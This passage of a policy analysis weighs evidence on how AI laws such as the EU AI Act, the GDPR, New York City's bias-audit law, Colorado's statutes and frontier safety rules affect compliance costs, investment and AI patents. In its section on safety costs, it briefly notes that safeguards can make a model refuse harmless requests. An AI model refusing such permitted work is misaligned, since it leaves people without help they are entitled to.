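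The best evidence on uncertainty that Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite is a study of US medical devices. The first company to introduce a new kind of device spends about a third longer in approval than companies that follow with similar devices. Unclear requirements are probably part of the cause, because the delays shrink when the regulator publishes objective guidance. New technology is also harder to assess, which could explain some of the delay.

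They also cite studies that link regulatory uncertainty to lower research investment, fewer patents, and slower development of medical uses for nanotechnology. Some of this evidence is rather distant from AI law, since one of the studies is about uncertainty over monetary policy.

The comparison with medical devices is also imperfect because an American device company waits for a regulator's decision, whereas the AI Act mostly relies on firms to show that they meet technical standards. The legal scholar Deirdre Ahern explains in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) that the law borrowed this approach from product safety rules. Standards therefore serve the purpose that guidance served for medical devices, and the AI Act's standards are late.

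The Commission's proposal to amend the law warned that such delays could raise costs and slow innovation. A firm that cannot consult a standard has to pay lawyers and engineers to guess what it will contain, and may have to redo the work later. The estimates by Renda and colleagues leave out this cost of uncertainty. An analysis for the UK government criticises their study for this omission and for ignoring effects on consumers' trust.

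Companies in the United States also face legal uncertainty. Since President Trump's order against state AI laws, companies in California have had to comply with state rules that federal lawyers may try to overturn. Vinals Musquera and Brennen warn that the order may itself disrupt innovation.

### Meta's training data in the UK and the EU

A dispute over Meta's AI training comes close to isolating the effect of legal uncertainty, because the UK and the EU applied almost the same law to the same plan. In May 2024, Meta told European users that it would train its Llama models on what they had posted on Facebook and Instagram since 2007, excluding private chats. Meta relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis instead of asking for consent, but users could object. *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025) describes what happened next.

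| Date | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2024 | The privacy group noyb complains to 11 national regulators | |
| 14 June 2024 | Meta pauses its plan at the Irish regulator's request | Meta also pauses its plan |
| 13 September 2024 | Plan still on hold | Meta announces that it will go ahead |
| 17 December 2024 | The joint board of EU regulators issues an opinion | |

In the UK, Meta made it easier for users to object and gave them more time to do so. The British regulator let Meta go ahead without formally approving the plan, on the understanding that the company would have to prove its compliance if challenged.

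The Irish regulator leads on Meta in the EU because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. Other national regulators had often challenged the Irish regulator's decisions and the joint board had overruled it, so this time it asked the board first. Six months after the pause, the board explained how to assess a claim of legitimate interest but left national regulators to judge each model themselves.

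Arnal concludes that the problem is how the EU applies the GDPR, rather than the law itself. She counts 46 potentially different interpretations: 27 from national regulators, 16 from the German states, and one each from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. When the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular, Italy's regulator blocked it, while those in France and Spain opened investigations. Regulators in three member states disagree with the others about the legal basis for using personal data in clinical trials. Arnal wants the regulators' joint board to have more power and resources, and she wants its decisions to bind them.

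The Meta case supports Arnal's argument well, since differences in the text of the law cannot explain why one side took three months and the other at least six. But it is a single case, involving a company with exceptional legal resources. Arnal expects this uncertainty to hurt smaller firms more, which is plausible, but the case provides no direct evidence of it. Small developers may also attract less attention from regulators and campaigners.

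In noyb's view, Meta had no legitimate interest in using the posts, and users should not have had to act to protect them. A quick decision that a court later overturned could leave Meta with a model trained on unlawfully used data, which might make the model itself unlawful to offer. The British approach let Meta proceed without full legal certainty. Still, the contrast with the EU helps explain why companies sometimes release models in the UK first.

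### Regulatory sandboxes

The AI Act mainly tries to reduce legal uncertainty through regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products for a limited time under the supervision of a regulator, who explains how the rules apply before the products go to market. The UK's financial regulator opened the first one for financial technology firms in 2016, and about 70% of EU member states have since set up their own. The 2024 text of the AI Act required every member state to have one for AI by August 2026, with priority for small firms and start-ups.

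Researchers know little about how well regulatory sandboxes work. Ahern cites studies that found more venture investment in financial technology after countries introduced sandboxes, but countries may have opened them because the industry was already growing. Governments report mixed results on whether sandboxes increased competition. Sandboxes also need a lot of staff for each participant, so they help only a few selected firms.

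AI firms may have less reason to join a sandbox than financial firms did. In some financial sandboxes, regulators relax certain rules during the test, but Ahern finds that the AI Act does not allow this. A product that completes the test is not presumed to comply with the law, whereas one that follows an official standard is. Firms may also hesitate to show confidential designs to the authority that could later fine them. If regulators interpret the Act differently in each national sandbox, firms could choose the most lenient one, which would add to the inconsistency that Arnal describes.

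### Postponing the AI Act

The Digital Omnibus gave firms another 16 months to prepare for the duties on uses such as hiring and credit, but it hardly changed what they will have to do. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the requirements for risk management, data governance and human oversight are unchanged. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August 2026 as scheduled.

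No study has yet measured the effect of the delay on investment or new products. The delay could reduce both compliance costs and legal uncertainty. Firms can spread the cost over a longer period, and if the missing standards appear in time, firms can avoid paying for work they would later have to redo. But firms may also conclude that the EU will change the dates again, which would give them a reason to keep waiting. The firm with the €1 million product would be in the same position if the regulator announced that its decision would take another year.

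Raposo thinks the reform left the main faults in place, including too much regulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. Three political scientists, whose study is summarised in University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, call the Act a "rigidity trap" because adjusting it has proved harder than repealing parts of it. They prefer the American practice of regulating specific harms state by state, which leaves more room to learn from experience. That practice can also create uncertainty, since a firm may face different rules in each state.

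The delay also penalised firms that had prepared on time. A company that bought a quality system for the original August 2026 deadline paid for it more than a year before a rival that had done nothing. The company that prepared early may well wait longer before preparing for the next deadline.

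## Bias audits, impact assessments and frontier safety rules

The AI Act's duties for hiring software will not apply until December 2027, but New York City's narrower law on such software, Local Law 144, has applied to employers since July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Like most algorithmic accountability rules, it mainly affects organisations that use AI. The newer safety laws in California and New York State instead cover the few companies that train frontier models.

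### New York City's bias audits

An employer that uses software to score or rank candidates in New York City must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If the software recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so an employer may keep using software with a ratio of 0.75 as long as it publishes the figure. But by a convention in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. An employer with a bad result may therefore prefer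 risking the city's fine to publishing evidence that could be used against it in a lawsuit.

The law also applies only to software that replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets this test. Two companies could use the same product, but only one would need an audit because it gave the product's score more weight than any other factor.

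*Null Compliance* (2024), a study organised at Cornell University, examined how employers responded. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a keen applicant might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Even among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, only 14 had published an audit.

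The 95% of employers for which the students found no published audit did not necessarily break the law. They may use no such software, may have decided that the law does not cover them, or may have put the report where the students could not find it. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those the law requires to. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

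The published audits show suspiciously good results. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said many products on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

### Why low compliance settles nothing

If few employers obey a rule, its average effect will be small even if obeying it is very costly:

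$$\text{average effect} = \text{share that obey} \times \text{effect on those that obey}$$

If obeying Local Law 144 led employers to use AI for 20% fewer of their hires, and 5% of employers obeyed, use across the city would fall by 1%. A researcher could not distinguish that from ordinary fluctuations, so a study that found no change in the use of hiring software would not show that bias audits are harmless.

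Dividing the average effect by the share of employers that obey the law gives the effect on those employers only if the law did not affect anyone else. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City because of the law, though it still used it elsewhere. That employer had no audit to publish, but it reacted more strongly to the law than most employers that did have one. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also describes employers avoiding the software, but nobody knows how common this is.

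Comparing employers that published audits with those that did not would be no better, because employers with flattering results have more reason to publish.

The New York State comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the agency, which helps explain why it had received so few complaints.

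Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published audits. The 17 problems the comptroller found therefore concern the quality of those audits and are little guide to the much larger number of employers that published nothing. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to find out why complaints were so rare or to look for violations that nobody had reported.

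Enforcement may now become stricter. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the agency's new commissioner came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection regulator, and has generally taken a more aggressive approach. The city has also ordered a study of how such software affects employees (New York City Council, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026), but it is unlikely to show much about how the law affects companies that make hiring software.

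### An experiment with 1,245 managers

Few employers visibly obey Local Law 144, so the better causal evidence on accountability rules comes from a survey experiment. In August 2019, Lee, Larsen and colleagues randomly divided 1,245 American managers into five groups of about equal size (*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, 2019). The managers worked in healthcare, transport or retail, at businesses with at least 50 employees.

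Everyone read a short introduction about companies' growing use of AI. The control group then read about the need to consider bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of the law. Each of the other groups read about one kind of regulation:

- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill then before Congress that would have made firms disclose how their AI systems work and what effects they have
- the plans of the federal agency for the manager's own industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for healthcare
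- existing laws on negligence, employment and civil rights, which already apply to AI
- California's privacy law, which was about to take effect

The researchers then asked the managers in how many business processes they would adopt AI the following year, and the average answer was 3.4. Managers who had read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act planned 0.55 fewer, or 16%. The text about agency plans had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The privacy text significantly reduced planned adoption only after the researchers adjusted for differences between the managers and their firms.

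None of the texts significantly changed how much managers would budget for AI in the full sample, but they did change how managers would divide the money. The group that read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act moved 3 percentage points of the AI budget into developing a strategy, which received about 15% on average, and took most of it from training staff and buying software. So a rule might slow the spread of AI through a firm without reducing its AI spending.

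Reminding managers of laws that already bound them reduced planned adoption at least as much as describing a new one. The reminder added no legal burden, so the managers must have been reacting to risks they had forgotten or never understood. Some of the response to the Algorithmic Accountability Act probably had the same cause. The fall in planned adoption was also concentrated in firms with revenue below $10 million, most of which would have been exempt from the bill. The bill was aimed at firms with at least $50 million in revenue or data on more than a million consumers.

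The experiment therefore measures the effect of thinking about regulation, which may differ substantially from the effect of an actual rule. Managers spent about seven minutes on the survey, and their answers didn't commit them to anything. A manager facing a real rule could ask a lawyer whether it applied, and might find that rivals were adopting AI anyway. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and firms now find AI much harder to ignore.

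In the published version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), managers who read about regulation again cared more about issues such as safety but planned to adopt less AI. In an article for the think tank Brookings, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers add that a rule could slow firms that use AI while prompting firms that make it to invest in neglected areas. The experiment covered only users, so it cannot test the effect on firms that make AI.

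### Colorado's law before it applied

Colorado passed a much broader accountability law than New York City's in 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to manage the risk of discrimination and write impact assessments of the harm a system might do. The law never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, two months before it was due to apply, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

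Colorado's new law applies from 1 January 2027. It replaces the impact assessments with disclosure and consumer rights, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. It covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and healthcare. An organisation must tell people that it uses such software. If the decision goes against them, it must explain the software's role and let them correct inaccurate data. Small organisations must also comply, whereas similar rules that start in California on the same day exempt most of them, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*.

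Most claims of economic damage in Colorado concern the old law, and the best-known figures are forecasts. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, projected that the law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, cites this projection.

Very little of the $7 billion total comes from a cost that anyone could check. The institute estimated that the time firms would spend making their use of AI in personnel decisions comply with the law would eliminate 1,480 jobs and reduce output by $171 million in 2030, about 2% of the total. Much of the rest appears to depend on a projected 1% fall in productivity, which is surprisingly large for a law that regulated only some uses of AI.

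The Chamber also applied the 1% fall to the whole country and estimated a loss of up to $53.7 billion. That is less than eight times the loss projected for Colorado, although the American economy is roughly 50 times as large as Colorado's. Either at least one figure is badly wrong or the two measure different things.

An opinion article in the Colorado Sun, *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), goes further and cites a report in which the state chamber of commerce's foundation says the old law helped start a "tech-exodus". Companies may well have reconsidered their plans while they waited for the law, as they did before the GDPR. But a business group's report on a law it opposed is weak evidence of how many companies left or whether the law was the reason.

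No one has measured the cost of the replacement law either, since it does not yet apply. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber fairly complains that Colorado has published no quantitative estimate of what the detailed rules will cost. The state's attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, so enforcement could be too limited to reveal the law's effects, as it was in New York City.

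### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea went further than any American state by regulating the whole field under one law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Firms must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and providers of "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending must manage its risks and ensure human oversight. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

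Few firms would abandon a valuable product over a fine of that size, so any early effect on investment would more likely come from uncertainty or the cost of preparing for the law. That effect will be difficult to measure because the law also directs the government to support the AI industry.

Scores that rank countries' AI laws do not measure the laws' effect on AI capability. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions, including South Korea, but assesses only what their policies provide on paper and does not estimate the results.

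### Duties for frontier developers

Frontier safety rules apply to far fewer companies. The main ones are California's SB 53, New York State's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. All three call for a developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. The developer must also report serious incidents to the authorities.

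The EU code is formally voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. The code spells out how to meet these broad duties, and a developer that does not sign it must demonstrate compliance another way.

The details in the table come mostly from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. It measures training in FLOPs, the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs.

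| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ FLOPs | 10²⁶ FLOPs | 10²⁵ FLOPs |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
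| Outside evaluation | Developer discloses whether it used any | Developer discloses whether it used any | Required, with exceptions |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, mainly under existing EU law |

The tenfold difference in the training threshold matters more than differences in paperwork. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOPs and around fifteen more above 10²⁵. The EU's strictest duties would therefore cover about six times as many of the listed models as the American laws. Both counts are probably too low, because many developers no longer disclose how much computing power they use.

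The EU also asks developers to consider more kinds of harm than the American laws do. The American laws cover catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage, while the EU code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Neither American law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed much heavier duties, including maintaining the ability to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

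### Compliance cost beside training cost

Good estimates of what these rules cost developers are hard to find, and the Commission's study of the AI Act predates its chapter on general-purpose models. A rough calculation still gives a sense of scale. Suppose a developer needs 20 specialists to test models, write the documents and deal with regulators, at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. (Both numbers are invented, and a real team could be smaller or larger.)

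The thresholds in SB 1047 are a convenient guide to training costs. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs at a computing cost of at least $100 million, and modified models that took 10²⁵ FLOPs and at least $10 million. The last column assumes that the developer would do 80% of the safety work without any law.

| Cost of the training run | Whole team, as share of training cost | Work added by the law |
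|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100% | 20% |
| $100 million | 10% | 2% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% |

For a developer that spends $1 billion on a training run, the cost of the team is trivial. For a company near the EU's lower threshold, the same team would double the cost of the model. Such a company would surely hire fewer people, but some of the work is the same whatever the company's size, as it is under the AI Act's high-risk rules. The burden is therefore a bigger concern for a small European developer than for OpenAI or Google. California and New York avoid most of this problem with their revenue threshold, since any company above it would spend at most 2% of its annual revenue on a $10 million team.

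The calculation leaves out any delay the rules cause to a model's release, which could cost much more than staff. If a new model would bring in an extra $1.2 billion a year, each month of delay would postpone $100 million of revenue, ten times the yearly cost of the team.

### Investment and release dates since the rules began

No one has reliably estimated SB 53's causal effect on investment in California, and doing so may be impossible. The law has applied for less than a year, during an AI boom in which a few enormous deals dominate investment totals. Researchers also lack a comparison group, because most leading American developers are based in California, and one that moved to Texas would probably still have to comply if it kept its Californian customers.

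The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker, a website that follows state laws, so any effect so far must have come from people anticipating it. Developers that already publish a safety framework for California will have little more to do, although they will need to report incidents faster.

SB 53 could in principle delay a release, because a developer must publish information about a new frontier model by the time it launches. But the developer does not need approval to launch, so it should lose little time if it is well prepared. A longer delay would suggest that the company had found something worrying in its tests or had not done them.

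European regulators gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models in August 2026. Researchers have no established estimate of how this power affects release dates. A late European release since then would not be enough to show an effect, because developers also hold products back over the GDPR, competition law or a shortage of computing power, and some had withheld models from Europe well before August.

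On 12 June 2026, according to CSIS, the US government ordered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models closed to anyone who was not a US citizen. A comparison of European and American release dates that included those models could attribute the effect of that order to EU rules. A better test would compare models just above and just below 10²⁵ FLOPs, since the strictest EU duties mostly apply only to models above that threshold. If those duties cause delays, the gap between American and European release dates should have grown more for the larger models after August. But there are only a handful of releases on each side, so the test would detect only a very large effect.

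### Whether safety work costs capability

One argument is that safety rules weaken developers by diverting scarce skilled researchers and computing power from improving models to testing them for dangerous abilities. Safeguards can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and rivals may learn something useful from a published safety framework. Even a small loss could matter if competitors in other countries do none of this work.

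American thresholds exempt some of those competitors. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of its R1 model at about $6 million, although the experiments that led to it probably cost far more. An earlier draft of the RAISE Act was meant to cover cheap models made by "distillation", which means training a small model on a larger one's output, but the final text does not. A capable Chinese model could therefore be exempt from duties that apply to OpenAI.

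Defenders reply that leading developers already do most of what the laws require. Twenty AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and Anthropic proposed its own transparency law. University of Oxford researchers found in a 2025 comparison, cited by CSIS, that companies' published frameworks largely matched the EU code. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let a US government body test models before release, which neither state law requires.

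The reply is convincing about what companies promise but less so about what they do. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that only three of seven leading companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. Another group, grading companies on the Seoul promises, gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse. If those assessments are right, the laws would add little work for the most careful developers and much more for the rest. Supporters of a rule cannot claim both that it requires no extra work from any company and that it makes models much safer, because companies would have to do something differently for safety to improve.

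But safety work can also support AI capability. Training models on human feedback, a technique that safety researchers helped to develop, made chatbots much more useful. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opposes "onerous regulation" but calls for investment in understanding, controlling and testing AI systems. Banks and hospitals may also be more willing to buy a model that has been properly tested.

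The laws that passed are the ones developers were most willing to accept. Legislators in California and New York removed compulsory outside evaluations after companies objected, and no later state bill revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Illinois has since approved a law that requires outside evaluations. If SB 53 costs developers almost nothing, that will be weak evidence that the Illinois law will cost them little, and even weaker evidence that a bill like SB 1047 would.

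## AI patents and research papers

Rules that raise costs, deter investors or discourage founders should eventually leave a country with fewer inventions and discoveries. Researchers usually measure these by counting patent applications and academic papers. Patent offices sort applications by technology, so AI patents are fairly easy to count. Tomić and Dragičević prefer applications to granted patents because a company applies soon after doing the research, while the date of a grant depends on how busy the patent office is.

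Studies of AI patents have reached conflicting conclusions about Europe. Two found that AI patenting in the EU fell because of the GDPR, while Tomić and Dragičević found that European AI patents grew faster than American ones around the time the AI Act was proposed.

### Fewer AI patents after the GDPR

In *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025) studied 559,962 AI patents from 48 countries, using US patent office records from 2000 to 2019. They used difference-in-differences to compare EU members with countries that had less strict privacy laws. From 2011, which they treat as the year the EU announced the GDPR, EU countries produced 10.8% fewer AI patents a year, after adjusting for the earlier difference between the two groups.

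The groups had followed similar trends from 2003 to 2010. The result held in many checks, including when the researchers left out the countries with the most people or the most patents, shortened the period before 2011, or counted AI papers or AI companies instead of patents. Their main model has no country fixed effects, which account for permanent differences between countries, because these would have hidden the influence of national culture that they also wanted to study. They got a consistent result when they added fixed effects in a separate check.

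The choice of 2011 is harder to defend. That year, the EU's data protection supervisor published its views on reforming the 1995 rules. The European Commission did not propose the GDPR until 2012, and firms did not have to follow it until 2018. Some large companies may have started preparing in 2011, but most inventors had probably never heard of the reform.

A debt crisis was also spreading through the euro area at the time. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and helped start a boom in deep learning, which American companies soon led. Either event could have left European inventors behind. The result held when the biggest patenting countries were excluded, so the American boom is probably not the whole explanation. The debt crisis remains a plausible explanation, although Yoon and colleagues adjusted for economic growth and research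 spending.

They also tried 2016 and 2018 as start dates and again found a negative effect. But a gap that opened in 2011 for any reason would still have been there in 2016 and 2018, so all three dates would show a fall. It would be more informative to know whether the gap widened again once the law applied.

The comparison group leaves out Japan, South Korea, Israel and Switzerland, on the grounds that their privacy laws were about as strict as the GDPR. But the EU formally recognised Japan's law as equivalent only in 2019, and South Korea's only in 2021. The group does include India, which resembles Germany much less than Japan and South Korea do. If AI patenting in Japan and South Korea also slowed after 2011, the GDPR would be an unlikely cause of Europe's slowdown.

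The effect varied widely with national culture, which Yoon and colleagues measured with scores that began as surveys of IBM employees around 1970. They report that EU countries with very low scores for "indulgence" produced about 103% fewer AI patents. The correct figure is 64%, because the 103% is a difference in logarithms, not a percentage. The loss was also larger in countries where people more readily accept unequal power. That score is closely related to wealth, so the pattern may only mean that poorer EU countries fell behind. These countries probably produce few of Europe's AI patents, so even a large percentage fall there would barely reduce the EU total.

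### A shift towards methods that need less data

A law on personal data may affect some kinds of AI research more than others. A neural network that predicts illness may need millions of patient records, while a program that uses simulated data or rules written by doctors needs few or none. In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) sorted AI technologies by how much data they use and examined patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021.

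After the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to EU markets filed more patents on data-saving methods and fewer on data-intensive ones. The theory of directed technical change predicts this kind of shift, though Martin and von Grafenstein describe this one as small.

Firms based in the EU accounted for most of it. American firms that sell in Europe can still train their systems on data from American customers, which may be why they changed less.

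Frey and colleagues also conclude that the GDPR seems to have reduced total AI patenting in the EU and strengthened established firms. They repeat both points, again cautiously, in *Redirecting AI* (2025), a column on the economics site VoxEU. The evidence for a fall in the total is weaker than the evidence for a shift between methods, because a general slump among European firms could explain a lower total but not a rise in data-saving patents. Established firms were also increasing their share of AI patents worldwide during the 2010s, so some of their gain in Europe would have happened without the GDPR.

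A country can shift towards data-saving methods without becoming less capable. For example, a factory that produces few faulty parts has few pictures of them to train on, so software that can learn from a handful is useful there. But most AI inventors moved towards data-intensive methods during the 2010s, and the large language models that followed depend on enormous amounts of text. If European firms gained less experience with such methods just before they became valuable, patent counts could understate the loss. This is speculative, since the patent data end in 2021.

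### Faster growth in Europe than in America

Tomić and Dragičević counted applications to the European Patent Office instead, including about 102,000 on AI. They compared the yearly average for 2016–2020 with 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Applications from the EU rose by 97.9%, compared with 78.6% for the United States and 102.3% for the rest of the world.

These figures provide almost no evidence about the AI Act's effect. The "after" period is only 2021, and the Commission did not publish its proposal until late April that year. The EU adopted the law three years later. Most of the inventions that companies tried to patent in 2021 must have come from research that began before the proposal came out. The Chips Act, which Tomić and Dragičević treat as part of the same policy package, cannot explain the growth either, because the EU adopted it in 2023.

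The calculation also picks up growth from before the proposal. If patents grow at a steady yearly rate $g$ from 2016 onwards, then

$$\frac{\text{patents in 2021}}{\text{average for 2016–2020}} = \frac{5g\,(1+g)^5}{(1+g)^5-1}$$

If $g$ is 28% for Europe and 23% for America, and nothing changed in 2021, the formula gives increases of 97% and 78%, almost exactly the reported figures. Europe's faster growth may therefore have begun years before anyone was considering the AI Act.

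A synthetic control should handle this problem better because it matches the EU's path before the proposal. Tomić and Dragičević built one from the United States (50%), the United Kingdom (22%), South Korea (19%) and Switzerland (10%). After the proposal, the EU was 3.8 percentage points above the synthetic control on their measure of AI patenting. In placebo tests with 11 other countries, the EU's result ranked seventh of the 12, for a p-value of 0.58, so a result like this would be common even if the proposal had no effect. With so few countries, even the most extreme result would not have met the usual 5% threshold.

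In the same test, AI patents grew by 87% in the EU and by 51% in the United Kingdom, where the AI Act does not apply. This is some evidence against an immediate collapse in European research, though Brexit may have held British inventors back.

Tomić and Dragičević think that firms responded to years of EU policy signals rather than to the proposal. They counted 17 named EU policy documents on AI and found that the running total predicted AI patents much better than the date of the proposal did. But both the total and the number of patents rose throughout the period, and officials write more about a technology when it is growing, so the documents may have followed the patents.

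### Privacy patents and the quality filter

The same study's test of the GDPR covers patents in computer security and cryptography, not AI. Companies use these technologies to protect data, so the GDPR should increase demand for them. The test would therefore be of limited use for judging the GDPR's effect on AI research, whatever its result.

Applications from the EU in these fields rose by 22.6% between 2015–2017 and 2019–2022, while American applications rose by 47.4%. A synthetic control also put the EU 4.6 percentage points behind, but the p-value was 0.25. Tomić and Dragičević suspected that many American applications were of little value, so they repeated the comparison using only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three.

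| Growth in applications | EU, all | US, all | EU, filtered | US, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy technology | +22.6% | +47.4% | +70.9% | +44.2% |
| AI | +97.9% | +78.6% | +126.7% | +104.9% |

Applying the filter moves Europe from 25 points behind in privacy technology to 27 points ahead. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the GDPR discouraged trivial patents while firms kept working on important ones.

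However, the filter measures international cooperation rather than quality. A patent from a team in Munich, Paris and Amsterdam passes, while one from a team in Boston, Austin and San Francisco fails, however good the invention. EU research grants often require partners from several countries, so the number of European patents that pass could rise even if their quality stayed the same. The filter is used as a stand-in for "triadic" patents, which companies file in Europe, Japan and the United States because they expect the invention to be worth protecting in all three. Counting triadic patents directly, or counting how often later patents cite each patent, would be better.

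The paper's own checks raise further doubts about the GDPR results. The EU and its comparators may not have been on parallel trends before 2018. In a placebo test, the GDPR also appeared to affect green technology patents, though there is no obvious reason why it would.

### Why the patent studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Tomić and Dragičević did not test the effect of the GDPR on AI patents. *The effect of the GDPR on AI innovation* (Desmet, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, did test it. It compared the EU with a synthetic control drawn from nine countries, including Norway, which also applies the GDPR. After 2018, the EU had 1.3 more AI patents per million people than the control, while an ordinary regression gave a small negative effect. Neither result was statistically significant.

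| | Yoon and colleagues | Frey and colleagues | Desmet | Tomić and Dragičević |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | GDPR | GDPR | GDPR | AI Act |
| Years covered | 2000–2019 | 2010–2021 | 2014–2020 | 2016–2021 |
| Start of the effect | 2011 | GDPR | 2018 | 2021 |
| Main comparison | Countries with weaker privacy laws | Applicants less exposed to the EU | Weighted mix of nine countries | United States |
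| AI patents in the EU | 10.8% fewer | Fewer | No significant change | Faster growth |

A study's findings may depend as much on which patent office's records it uses as on which law it examines. Companies usually patent at home first and pay for protection abroad only if an invention seems valuable enough. American records therefore include many minor American inventions but relatively few minor European ones, and European records have the opposite bias. Comparing trends removes this bias only if it stays constant. If an AI boom led companies everywhere to patent many small improvements at home, each office's records would show its own region pulling ahead. Yoon and colleagues used American records and found that Europe fell behind, whereas Tomić and Dragičević used European records and found that Europe grew faster.

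Researchers could check this by counting only inventions that companies tried to patent in both Europe and the United States. Until someone does, the shift towards data-saving methods is the most convincing finding about the GDPR and AI patents. Total AI patenting may have fallen by around a tenth, but the evidence for that depends too much on a date seven years before the law applied.

### Inventors on both sides of the Atlantic

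Draghi and others have warned that Europe trains researchers who then work for American companies. Tomić and Dragičević tested this with the addresses on AI patents, which show where each inventor lives and where the company applying for the patent is based. They split each patent between the countries involved, so the numbers below include fractions.

| AI patents | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
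| Inventor in the EU, American applicant | 33.5 | 72.2 | 76.6 |
| Inventor in the US, EU applicant | 80.9 | 101.2 | 98.3 |

More inventors in the United States worked for European companies than the other way round. Inventors living in the EU contributed only 3% to 4% of the work behind American companies' AI patents. Tomić and Dragičević infer that AI talent flows from the United States to the EU and that the popular account of a brain drain is wrong.

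The data cannot support that conclusion, because a patent records where an inventor lives, not where they grew up or studied. A French researcher who moved to California in 2015 and now works for Google counts as an American inventor. Draghi is worried about the people who have already moved, and the test misses all of them. An American inventor with a European employer also doesn't have to move anywhere. A German carmaker that opens a laboratory in Silicon Valley would add to the supposed flow of talent to Europe, even if it opened the laboratory because it could not find enough AI researchers at home.

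The trend is also less favourable to Europe than the totals. Patents by EU inventors for American companies more than doubled between 2018 and 2022, while patents by American inventors for EU companies rose by about a fifth. These years all come after the EU adopted the GDPR, so the figures cannot show whether the law affected anyone's choice of employer. A better test would follow individual researchers through their careers.

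### Medical devices and the AI Act

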